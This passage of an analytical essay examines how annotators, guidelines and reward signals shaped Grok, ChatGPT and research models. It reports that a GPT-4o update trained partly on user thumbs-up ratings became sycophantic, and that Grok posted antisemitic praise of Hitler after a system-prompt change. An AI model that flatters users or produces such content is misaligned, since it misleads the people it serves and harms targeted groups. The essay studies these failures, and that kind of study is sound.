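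xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these standing instructions. On the same questions, it gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This comparison has received less attention, but it is the most useful result for the question of annotation because the business version should show the influence of training, including the tutors' work, most directly. Five months after the leak, that version did not stand out as right-wing. Lee similarly mentions that when xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, users on X complained that its answers were becoming more "woke" as the model improved, though such complaints are weak evidence.

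The guidelines may still have had an effect. Without them, the unprompted Grok might have been further to the left than its rivals, in which case the tutors would have made the correction xAI says it wanted. Or the guidelines may have changed answers on subjects that the 41 questions barely covered, such as racism against white people. But the result is evidence against the strongest reading of the leak, that the tutors had already made the model itself partisan.

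Grok stood out more in measurements from 2026. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six assistants, using scripted users who differed only in political identity. On abortion, Grok agreed with conservative users and gave centrist answers to liberal ones. It also accommodated climate sceptics more than any other assistant did. Grok 3 had also accommodated liberal users on abortion, but Grok 4.3, which xAI released in April 2026, did not. Timoneda describes the newer version as significantly more conservative but writes that its average position stayed flat, so a single bias score would not have shown the change.

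*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from the Swedish election campaign. Grok's positions correlated with those of the other models at 0.63 on average, compared with 0.82 for both Claude and Gemini. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.9, close to the +2 of two right-wing parties, the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats. The other models averaged +0.8. They also leaned towards introducing a third legal gender (+0.8), which Grok opposed (−0.5). Grok therefore took the conservative side on both proposals, while the other models mildly supported one conservative proposal and one progressive one.

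Grok also writes Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) reports that early studies found it less neutral on politicians than Wikipedia and further to the right in its framing. Encyclopedia articles and chat answers are different products, so this only loosely supports the other findings.

### Why these measurements cannot isolate the tutors

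Between 2025 and 2026, xAI changed Grok's model and standing instructions, and probably the text it learned from. A comparison of Grok across those two years therefore reflects all of these changes together. Timoneda points out that developers disclose only part of the development process, so an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a behaviour.

Even a questionnaire may partly measure the effect of the system prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reprints the one that xAI used for Grok 4. If a political question forces a certain format or a partisan response, the prompt permits Grok to ignore the restriction and take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Survey items with fixed options force a format in this way. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), which tested Grok 4.3 and a small OpenAI model, also identifies the way researchers construct their prompts as a confound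 in measured political stance.

Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 show how hard it is to separate these causes, even when the change is sudden. Over the 4 July weekend xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. The timing suggests that the system prompt contributed, but the prompt did not mention Hitler, so something else must have influenced how Grok interpreted it. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, considers it likely that Grok's training and the material it gathers both played a part. Musk had also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" material to train on, though CBS News notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used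 it. The tutors may have contributed by rewarding provocative answers, or they may have played no part.

xAI could settle the question with the kind of experiment that OpenAI could have run on its hedging guideline, this time varying the passages on "woke ideology". It would also have to test the resulting models with no system prompt and no access to posts on X. Outsiders lack even the basic facts they would need to approximate this. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, from a university centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gives xAI zero for explaining how it acquires its data, a category that includes human annotation.

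### A smaller and more specialised team

xAI also changed the tutors. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 of them, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) relays from Business Insider. That was about a third of a team of 1,500, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. Leaked screenshots had already shown that xAI had deactivated the accounts of at least nine senior people on the team that managed the tutors, Futurism's *Fire in the Hole* reports. Tutors earned between $35 and $65 an hour.

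Most of the workers xAI laid off were generalists. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes a post in which xAI promised to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, hiring in fields such as medicine, finance and science. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reports that xAI had stopped recruiting specialists by June 2026, but the source is a minor financial site and may be unreliable.

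The change of staff is another difference between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. A doctor who rates medical answers is a source of evidence in Coyne's terms, but her training gives her no special standing on abortion law or diversity programmes. If the generalists used to rate most of the political answers, the labels could have shifted when they left, even if the guidelines stayed the same.

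## ChatGPT: user ratings in 2025 and contractor ratings in 2026

OpenAI and xAI paid the people who rated answers for InstructGPT and Grok, and told them what to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI gave new weight to ratings from ChatGPT users, whom it neither paid nor instructed. Within days it withdrew the resulting model because it flattered users. By September 2026 OpenAI had hundreds of paid annotators rating ChatGPT's answers under guidelines that discourage flattery.

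### A reward signal made from thumbs

The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had added to ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated several times since. The April 2025 version praised users too much, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

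*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT. The company first trains a model to imitate good answers, then trains it with several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Staff test many small changes separately and combine them into one model.

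The April update changed the use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings probably added to the shift towards flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Adding a second reward signal can weaken the influence of the first, even if the first doesn't change. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 1 point higher, users' ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.5, training on the primary signal alone makes the model candid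 88% of the time. This falls to 73% when users' ratings get a fifth of the weight, 50% at two fifths, and 38% at one half. These figures are invented, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights.

A click also contains less information than a preference label. A user who is told that her plan is brilliant can approve of that answer, but she usually hasn't seen a candid one to compare it with. The signal also excludes users who don't click.

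OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment in it that separates the effects of the changes. ChatGPT's memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI tests changes separately before combining them, so it could presumably have measured flattery in a version with only the new reward signal.

It's also unclear whether the primary signal included labels from paid annotators, AI feedback or both, so the episode doesn't show that annotators resist flattery better than users do. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested often scored agreement with a mistaken user above a correction.

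### Tests that users passed and experts doubted

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions with real users, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured flattery specifically, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

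Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that this one "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against its metrics and launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was a poor check on a reward signal made from users' ratings because it relied on the same kind of judgement. If users tend to approve of flattery, they will click thumbs-up on it during both training and the test. The expert testers applied a different standard because they knew the Model Spec well, and it already discouraged flattery. But that rule had little effect as long as no launch test measured whether the model followed it.

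OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. In effect, this gives the company more power to overrule its users' ratings with its own judgement. Users' ratings had favoured flattery in this case, but OpenAI had decided how much weight to give them and whether to release the resulting model.

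### Half a billion possible raters

Replacing employed annotators with users seems to solve several problems. OpenAI would not need to screen 40 contractors for agreement with its researchers, and users know what they meant by their questions, whereas InstructGPT's annotators had to guess. The pool would also be enormous, since 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account.

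A pool of that size almost eliminates random error, but not a bias that the raters share. If 60% of users prefer a flattering answer, a million ratings would only make OpenAI more certain that they do. Recruiting a wider range of people helps when groups want different things, but much less when most of them share the same bias.

OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy hearing that a plan is brilliant and regret it after losing money, but her click records only the enjoyment. In Coyne's terms, the click is evidence of what she liked at that moment and gives her no authority over how ChatGPT should treat everyone else.

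OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help when users later find out that an answer misled them, but it would help less when they never find out or stay happy with the flattery for years.

### Project Lily

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media revealed an OpenAI programme called Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think each user wanted, and then rate and criticise several possible answers. The ratings run from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*.

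Under the guides, answers should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm", and should avoid flattery, emojis, patronising tones and the stock phrases International Business Times calls "AI-speak". ChatGPT should also not present itself as a person. According to examples in Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, it may say that it found some information, but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

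Here the employer uses its guidelines to counter a bias that raters are likely to have. Some annotators would probably enjoy a flattering answer as much as users did, or choose the one that sounds like a sympathetic friend, but the Lily guides require them to mark such answers down. As xAI did with its "hard yes" sample, the company decides in advance which answer should win.

OpenAI has a better argument that users would accept the correction. Users had approved flattering answers one at a time, but after the April update enough of them objected to the model as a whole that OpenAI thanked them for speaking up. The rules on emojis and restrained language are harder to defend this way because they are closer to matters of taste, and OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that a single default personality can't suit everyone.

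Guidelines against flattery could also go too far. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility. An annotator who has learned to look for flattery may mark down a response for a deserved compliment, or prefer a cold answer when the user is grieving. The words "appropriately warm" are presumably meant to prevent this, but each annotator still has to decide how much warmth is appropriate.

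Annotators have some influence of their own. When they summarise what a user wanted, they provide evidence, and a mistaken summary can change which answer seems best. They have more information than InstructGPT's annotators did, because a note above the conversation sometimes describes what the user has asked ChatGPT in the past. When they judge tone, they act more like an extension of the company. Tom's Hardware reports that one reviewer told 404 Media the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. When two rules conflict, the annotator has to choose between them and may rely on her own taste.

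Contractors on the project mostly don't rate factual accuracy, beyond flagging obvious mistakes. If these ratings were the only reward signal, a false answer that was modest and well written could score higher than a true one with too many emojis. OpenAI probably has other teams or signals for accuracy, as Tom's Hardware also supposes.

OpenAI's choice of prompts also influences the result. By default, OpenAI can train on conversations from ChatGPT's free, Plus and Pro plans, but not on those from its business and education plans. The conversations annotators read therefore probably over-represent private use, including by people who treat ChatGPT as a therapist or friend. That may be useful for a project about flattery, though people who use ChatGPT at work may want a different tone.

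It is too early to say whether Lily has made ChatGPT less flattering. According to The Insider's Russian-language report on the leak, *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, the leaked material does not specify which model OpenAI is training this way, so outsiders can't compare the model before and after.

### Contractors who let a model do the work

Guidelines work only if annotators apply them. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) covers a wider set of OpenAI projects, which can include more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three contractors Cox spoke to said people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the rating, and one called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Nobody has published a count, so it's unclear how many ratings come from a model.

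Low pay doesn't seem to be the explanation, at least for Lily. The Insider reports that one reviewer in North America earned more than $50 an hour, and that the supplier Mercor ran the work through a recruiting firm called Crossing Hurdles. Another reviewer called the work "very rote," which suggests a different motive. A contractor who admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter said the work brought no joy and no sense of contributing to society.

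Some contractors on OpenAI projects check the work of others for signs of AI use, including repeated words, heavy use of the em dash and tasks finished suspiciously fast. According to an internal document, these reviewers must not use AI detection software, which the document describes as unreliable, and should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. They also may not explain their suspicions to the contractor, who could then hide AI use better.

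These rules are better at catching AI-written criticism than AI-made ratings, because a score of five out of seven has no writing style to examine. A contractor could ask a chatbot which answer is best, then write the criticism herself, and only her speed might reveal this. The secrecy also makes it hard for a contractor who writes quickly and likes em dashes to defend herself if she doesn't know what the reviewer noticed.

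Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox spoke to, said its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. The threat of removal gives contractors a strong reason to avoid being caught using a model, but much less reason to read two long answers carefully, which a reviewer can hardly check.

### Random, hostile and copied ratings

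A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The full remark appears in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, "since there are hundreds of other people also rating", but felt they were being paid to make AI worse.

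The arithmetic mostly supports the contractor's doubt. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Some of them could instead behave badly by choosing at random, choosing the answer they think is worse, or copying the choice of a chatbot that happens to prefer B.

| Behaviour | Votes for A if 20 annotators do this | Votes for A if 30 do this | A's share after training, with 30 and β = 0.5 |
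|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 66 | 64 | 76% |
| Pick the worse answer | 62 | 58 | 66% |
| Copy a chatbot that prefers B | 56 | 49 | 48% |

As before, random choices shrink A's lead without changing the expected winner. Deliberately bad choices reduce the lead twice as much per person, but more than half of the annotators would have to make them for B to win. If annotators copy the same chatbot and it picks B, 29 of 100 are enough for B to win.

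A single saboteur matters little when the reward model learns from many people. He matters more if most comparisons have only one annotator, as they did for InstructGPT, because no one can outvote him on the items he rates. Even then, the reward model also learns from thousands of other labels on similar prompts. Sabotage would be more serious if many contractors agreed on a target, such as rewarding every answer that criticises OpenAI, because their ratings would then be biased in the same direction.

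Contractors who copy a chatbot's judgments can create such a bias without coordinating. If hundreds of them use the same popular model, their ratings will share its leanings. Where the chatbot agrees with most people, the copied votes strengthen the majority. They do most of their damage on questions where the chatbot's preferences differ from the majority's, which are also the questions where human ratings are most useful.

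Suppose the chatbot is ChatGPT itself and it still somewhat favors agreeable answers. A contractor on a project meant to reduce flattery asks it to rate two replies, and it scores the flattering one higher. OpenAI would then be training its next model on the bias it had hired people to correct. No one has shown that this has happened. This scenario also differs from AI feedback, where the employer chooses the judging model and its principles and can test the model for bias.

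Checks on agreement could make the problem worse, because contractors who copy the same model will agree with one another more than careful people do, and a supplier that ranks its workers by agreement might reward them. Copied ratings can do harm even if every answer in the training data stays well written. This harm is different from the one described in the press coverage, which is model collapse, the loss of quality that can follow when models train on text from other models.

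### Annotators who contradict themselves

Honest annotators can also give unreliable labels, because they may have no settled opinion to report. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people often answer survey questions even when they have no real view, and may answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same happens in preference data. They report that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

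Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The researchers first looked for similar items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart, a threshold close to the typical spread of such differences.

One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The second case is easier to understand, because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to an identical question and answer from the same model. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them.

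The broader counts are less convincing. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings exceeded the threshold, but about half of those were for different answers to the same question, which can reasonably get different scores. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs exceeded it, but these came from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those the researchers themselves thought one prompt should get a higher rating.

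The other three pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, show the difference between random error and shared bias. In one pair, both prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app. About 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart, but some scored the first higher and others the second, so the averages differed by only one point. In another pair, both prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. A similar share, 24%, gave them very different ratings, and here the averages were 80 and 65. One version mentioned ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown, so the wording seems to have shifted the whole group's ratings, and adding annotators would not remove that gap.

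The 18.6% figure comes from PluriHarms alone and uses a different measure. The researchers used labels from three language models to sort the prompts into harm themes, then calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings and split the annotators at the median ratio. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five people and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. They compared votes from the more consistent half with votes from all annotators.

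The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be lenient, so their inconsistency doesn't cancel out. However, the measure of consistency may partly produce this result. Someone who rates everything about child safety between 95 and 100 looks very consistent, while someone who separates mild cases from severe ones has more variable ratings within the theme. Removing the second person would make the labels stricter without making them more accurate.

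The filter also has a smaller effect than the paper's summary suggests. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In the appendix, the majority changes on 17 prompts when only the consistent annotators vote, but also on 11 when only the inconsistent ones do. Some of these changes may come from using half as many people. The paper does not report a comparison with a randomly chosen half, which would help test this.

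The researchers did not train a reward model, and they say it remains open whether filtering would improve one. PluriHarms annotators also judge how harmful a request is, whereas preference annotators choose the better of two answers, which may be easier to do consistently. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of annotators can change labels for harm, but not how much it would change an assistant.

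Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted which annotators were inconsistent, so an employer couldn't use background to screen them out. Their cheapest suggestion is to repeat 5 to 8% of the items later and see whether each annotator gives a similar rating. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The contractor who chose at random would probably fail this check, but one who copied every rating from the same chatbot or always preferred flattery might well pass.

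## Experiments that train models on different groups of annotators

In the commercial cases, the annotators, the guidelines and the model usually changed together, or the company disclosed too little for outsiders to separate their effects. Researchers can better isolate the annotators' effect by keeping the texts, the task and the training method the same and changing only whose labels they use. This change will affect the model only if the groups label differently.

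### How differently groups rate the same text

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, measured how annotations vary with annotators' demographics using POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people. They recruited the annotators through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and matched them to the US population by sex, age and race. The annotators rated how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite emails were, rewrote emails to sound more polite, and answered reading comprehension questions.

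For the offensiveness task, 262 people rated 1,500 comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The researchers favoured borderline comments, where they expected background to matter most. Compared with White annotators, Black annotators rated the same comment 0.29 points higher on average and Hispanic annotators rated it 0.30 points lower, after adjusting for gender, age and education. People aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's ratings differed by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance.

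The differences by race and age are statistically significant, but each is less than a third of a point on a five-point scale. Individual annotators differed from each other much more than the groups did. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A gap in ratings may also disappear when annotators compare two answers. If one group finds every answer 0.29 points more offensive than another does, both will still pick the same answer as less offensive, and the difference in reward between the answers won't change. Background affects a preference label only when a group reacts more strongly to one of the two answers, for instance because only that answer insults the group.

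Pei and Jurgens also compared the ratings they collected with earlier annotators' scores for the same comments. White annotators' average ratings correlated with the old scores at 0.66, and those of Black and Asian annotators at about 0.4. They infer that the earlier annotators were probably White. They may be right, but a sample that matches the US population has many more White annotators per comment. Averaging more ratings reduces random error, so the White average would correlate better with the old scores whoever gave them.

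Annotators' backgrounds even predicted their scores on the reading questions, which have right answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, annotators with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher than those with a high school education. Employers who rely on annotators for facts therefore have some reason to care whom they hire, though they would learn more from a reading test than from a demographic survey.

### Models trained on one group's labels

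Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, trained a separate model on each group's labels. Their annotators saw two social media comments that said much the same thing about different people, such as men and women, and judged whether a moderator could fairly delete one and keep the other. The researchers paid 1,000 people to judge 20 pairs each, drawn from 1,500 pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed a lot. Each person gave their own opinion and guessed what the average American would think.

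Education made the clearest difference to personal opinions. Annotators with only a high school education had 21% lower odds than university graduates of accepting unequal treatment. For example, if 30% of graduates accepted it, about 25% of the high school group would. Men and women gave almost identical answers, and the difference between Republicans and Democrats could have been due to chance.

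The new labels alone were too hard to learn from, so Lerner and colleagues added about 6,900 pairs from an earlier project. Most of those pairs had only the guesses about the average American, so the researchers trained all their models on guesses and not on personal opinions. The two can differ in direction. Annotators aged 38 or over had 15% lower odds than younger ones of accepting unequal treatment themselves, but 27% higher odds of expecting the average American to accept it. (These directions follow the regression figures, which the paper's discussion reads the other way round.)

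The models were versions of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, and they only predicted the label. The researchers trained each version on 20 random splits of the data and tested it on labels from its own group and from the others. The table shows the average accuracy, measured so that guessing scores 50%.

| Whose labels the model had to predict | Model trained on the same group | Model trained on the other group |
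|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| White annotators | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Non-White annotators | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |

The middle column shows the worse result in four of the six rows, though one would expect it to show the better result in all of them. The two gender differences are within the margin of error. The model trained on White annotators' labels predicted non-White annotators better than the model trained on non-White annotators' labels did. Models trained on Democrats and on Republicans predicted Republicans equally well, at about 59%.

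Part of the explanation may be that the labels from every group were guesses about the view of the average American, so a model trained on one group's guesses could help predict another's. Some groups were also easier to predict regardless of the training data. For example, all the models in the political comparison did best on independents. Lerner and colleagues mention the amount of data and the disagreement within each group as possible reasons, but leave the question open.

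Changing the annotators changed the models. On a shared test set with labels from all annotators, the model trained on White annotators scored 64.2% and the one trained on non-White annotators scored 58.3%. Models also differed significantly by annotator gender and age. But training a model on a group's labels did not reliably make it represent that group, so an employer who hires more women or more Republicans can't assume that the reward model will represent them.

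Lerner and colleagues also combined the group models by vote, which gave each group equal weight regardless of how many labels it had supplied. This improved accuracy for eight of the nine groups they tested. Combining models often improves accuracy however they were trained, so the equal weighting may not explain the gain.

### Fine-tuning language models on each group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) could look for a change in behaviour because they trained models that write answers, whereas the BERT models only predicted labels. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts related to gender, and the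 answers came from an open model without safety filtering so that participants would see some bad ones.

About three people rated each answer, and in 85% of cases they didn't all give the same rating. According to Ali and colleagues, men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. On emotional awareness, conservatives rated the answers 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they are best read as changes in the odds of giving a higher rating. If a woman had a 50% chance of rating an answer above a certain level of toxicity, a man would have about a 45% chance. For emotional awareness, if a White participant had a 50% chance, a Black participant would have a 59% chance.

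The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained separate versions on women's and men's ratings, on liberals' and conservatives', and on White and Black participants', with the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers.

Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 4.6. In each comparison, the model that scored better was trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly. Training on women's toxicity ratings had no measurable effect on emotional awareness.

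This is the most direct evidence here that annotators' leanings can affect a model's behaviour. But GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were better. Its scores matched human experts' 85% of the time, so it is a reasonable judge overall, but that agreement doesn't establish whose idea of emotional awareness it applies. Black participants might have preferred answers from the model trained on their own ratings. Ali and colleagues could test this by asking each group to rate both models, as Lerner and colleagues tested each model on each group's labels.

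The same experiment included several decisions that an employer would normally make, and some of them had larger effects than the choice of annotators.

| Training data for toxicity | Reduction in toxicity compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 24.2 points |
| All ratings, three-point scale | 22.5 points |
| All ratings, two-point scale | 19.8 points |
| Average rating for each answer | 22.9 points |
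| Majority vote for each answer | 15.8 points |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 3.9 points |

Replacing all the ratings with a majority vote worsened the result by 8.4 points, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. The choice of algorithm had a larger effect. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points and GRPO by only 2.0. GRPO scores several sampled answers and favours those above the group's average.

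Some of these comparisons also changed the amount of data. The two-point scale left out neutral ratings, and few answers had unanimous ratings, so the model in the last row had very little to learn from. Majority voting and averaging both reduce about three labels per answer to one, but averaging worked almost as well as keeping every label. Majority voting therefore seems to have lost something more useful than the extra labels, perhaps the difference between an answer that people find slightly toxic and one they find extremely toxic.

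Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive approaches make models safer. Their results on majority voting support this, but their comparison of annotator groups doesn't, at least by their own measure. If men's ratings produce a more toxic model than women's, adding men to a team of women would presumably make the model slightly more toxic. There may still be good reasons of fairness or accuracy to include men, even if doing so doesn't lower the toxicity score.

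### Individuals differ more than groups

If background strongly affected ratings, a model should predict an annotator's ratings better when given the annotator's age, gender, race and education. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 147,648 ratings by 2,614 US annotators from five datasets, including POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. The study used Meta's Llama 3 8B with the kind of output layer that reward models have. Some versions received only the text, and others also received the annotator's description, identification number, or both.

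When the models predicted how annotators they had already seen would rate new texts, the descriptions helped a little and the identification numbers helped much more. Using both was barely better than using the numbers alone. Neither helped the models predict the ratings of annotators they had never seen.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the small benefit of the descriptions came mostly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. The descriptions brought no consistent benefit for annotators with common combinations. A unique description works like an identification number, and the models had mostly used it to learn the habits of particular people.

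A likely reason is that the effects of background are small. Orlikowski and colleagues cite Hu and Collier, who found that annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings across several datasets. Background can matter more when the text is about the annotator's own group, and Orlikowski and colleagues cite research that found effects of race using texts about anti-Black racism. Most texts in their own experiment were not chosen this way.

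This is compatible with Ali and colleagues' finding that the choice of group changed their models, because a difference too small to help much in predicting one person's choice can still change which answer the majority prefers. Suppose 53% of one group and 47% of another prefer answer A. A model that knew an annotator's group would guess her choice correctly only 53% of the time. But when β is low, training can amplify even a majority three points above half, so an employer who hired only from the first group could get a noticeably different assistant from one who hired only from the second.

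On a small team, such as the 20 or so people who produced most of Anthropic's early data, differences between individuals may affect the labels more than differences between groups. Two teams of that size could both be perfectly balanced by gender, race and politics and still produce quite different labels.

### Changing the question instead of the annotators

Annotators' choices also depend on how the employer asks for them. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 33 computer science students 720 items from data Anthropic had published. The students rated each answer on its own from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two answers to each prompt, saying which was better and by how much. The researchers kept the instructions deliberately vague and didn't define "quality".

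In the comparison task, two students made the same choice (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time. The preference implied by a student's ratings in the rating task matched the same student's choice in the comparison task only 60% of the time. So changing the question altered the choice about as often as asking a different student did. On a measure that corrects for chance and counts opposite choices as a larger disagreement than a choice paired with no preference, students agreed with themselves more (0.50) than with each other (0.40).

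The students also disagreed about different items in the two tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students' scores were at least three points apart, and found that only about a quarter of the ambiguous items in one task were ambiguous in the other. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the text.

That conclusion may be too strong, because only two students judged each item and nobody did the same task twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators sometimes contradict themselves even when the question stays the same, so some of the mismatch would probably have appeared without a change of format. The experiment also didn't compare groups of people, because its other annotators were language models. The models agreed closely with one another and less closely with the students, and they rarely agreed on which items were ambiguous.

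Still, the employer chooses whether annotators rate responses or compare them. Switching from one to the other can change the labels the same people give, even if the company never tells them what to prefer.

### How commercial training differs

The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest InstructGPT model. Only Ali et al. trained models to write answers. Lerner et al. and Orlikowski et al. trained models to predict labels, which is closer to building a reward model without using it to train a language model.

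The experiments also used few labels. Ali and colleagues had 5,475 ratings for each quality before dividing them by group, while Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2.

The most important difference between these experiments and commercial training is probably the guidelines. Ali and colleagues gave participants short definitions, Dsouza and Kovatchev left "quality" undefined, and Lerner and colleagues asked directly for opinions. A commercial employer can decide a label in advance, as xAI did with its "hard yes". The experiments therefore show what annotators can contribute when the employer leaves the decision to them. Their contribution is probably smaller on questions that detailed guidelines cover.

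These experiments also test a larger change in staff than any company is likely to make. Ali and colleagues replaced all the women with men, which changed toxicity by 3.5 points. If the effect is proportional to the change in the share of women, raising that share from 50% to 70% would reduce toxicity by only about 0.7 points.

### Did African annotators teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

The best-known claim about annotators' influence on a commercial model concerns the word "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) found that the frequency of "delves" in biomedical abstracts rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. It is one of 21 words they identified that rose sharply in use without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human scientists did.

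In April 2024 Alex Hern of the Guardian suggested that annotators may have taught ChatGPT their own English, since AI companies outsource annotation to Africa and "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) quotes a widely shared LinkedIn post in which a professor wonders whether Nigerian annotators also made ChatGPT's emails so polite. The paper criticises the popular remark that African English now sounds like a chatbot, because the remark implies that African English is legitimate only when it doesn't resemble a machine's.

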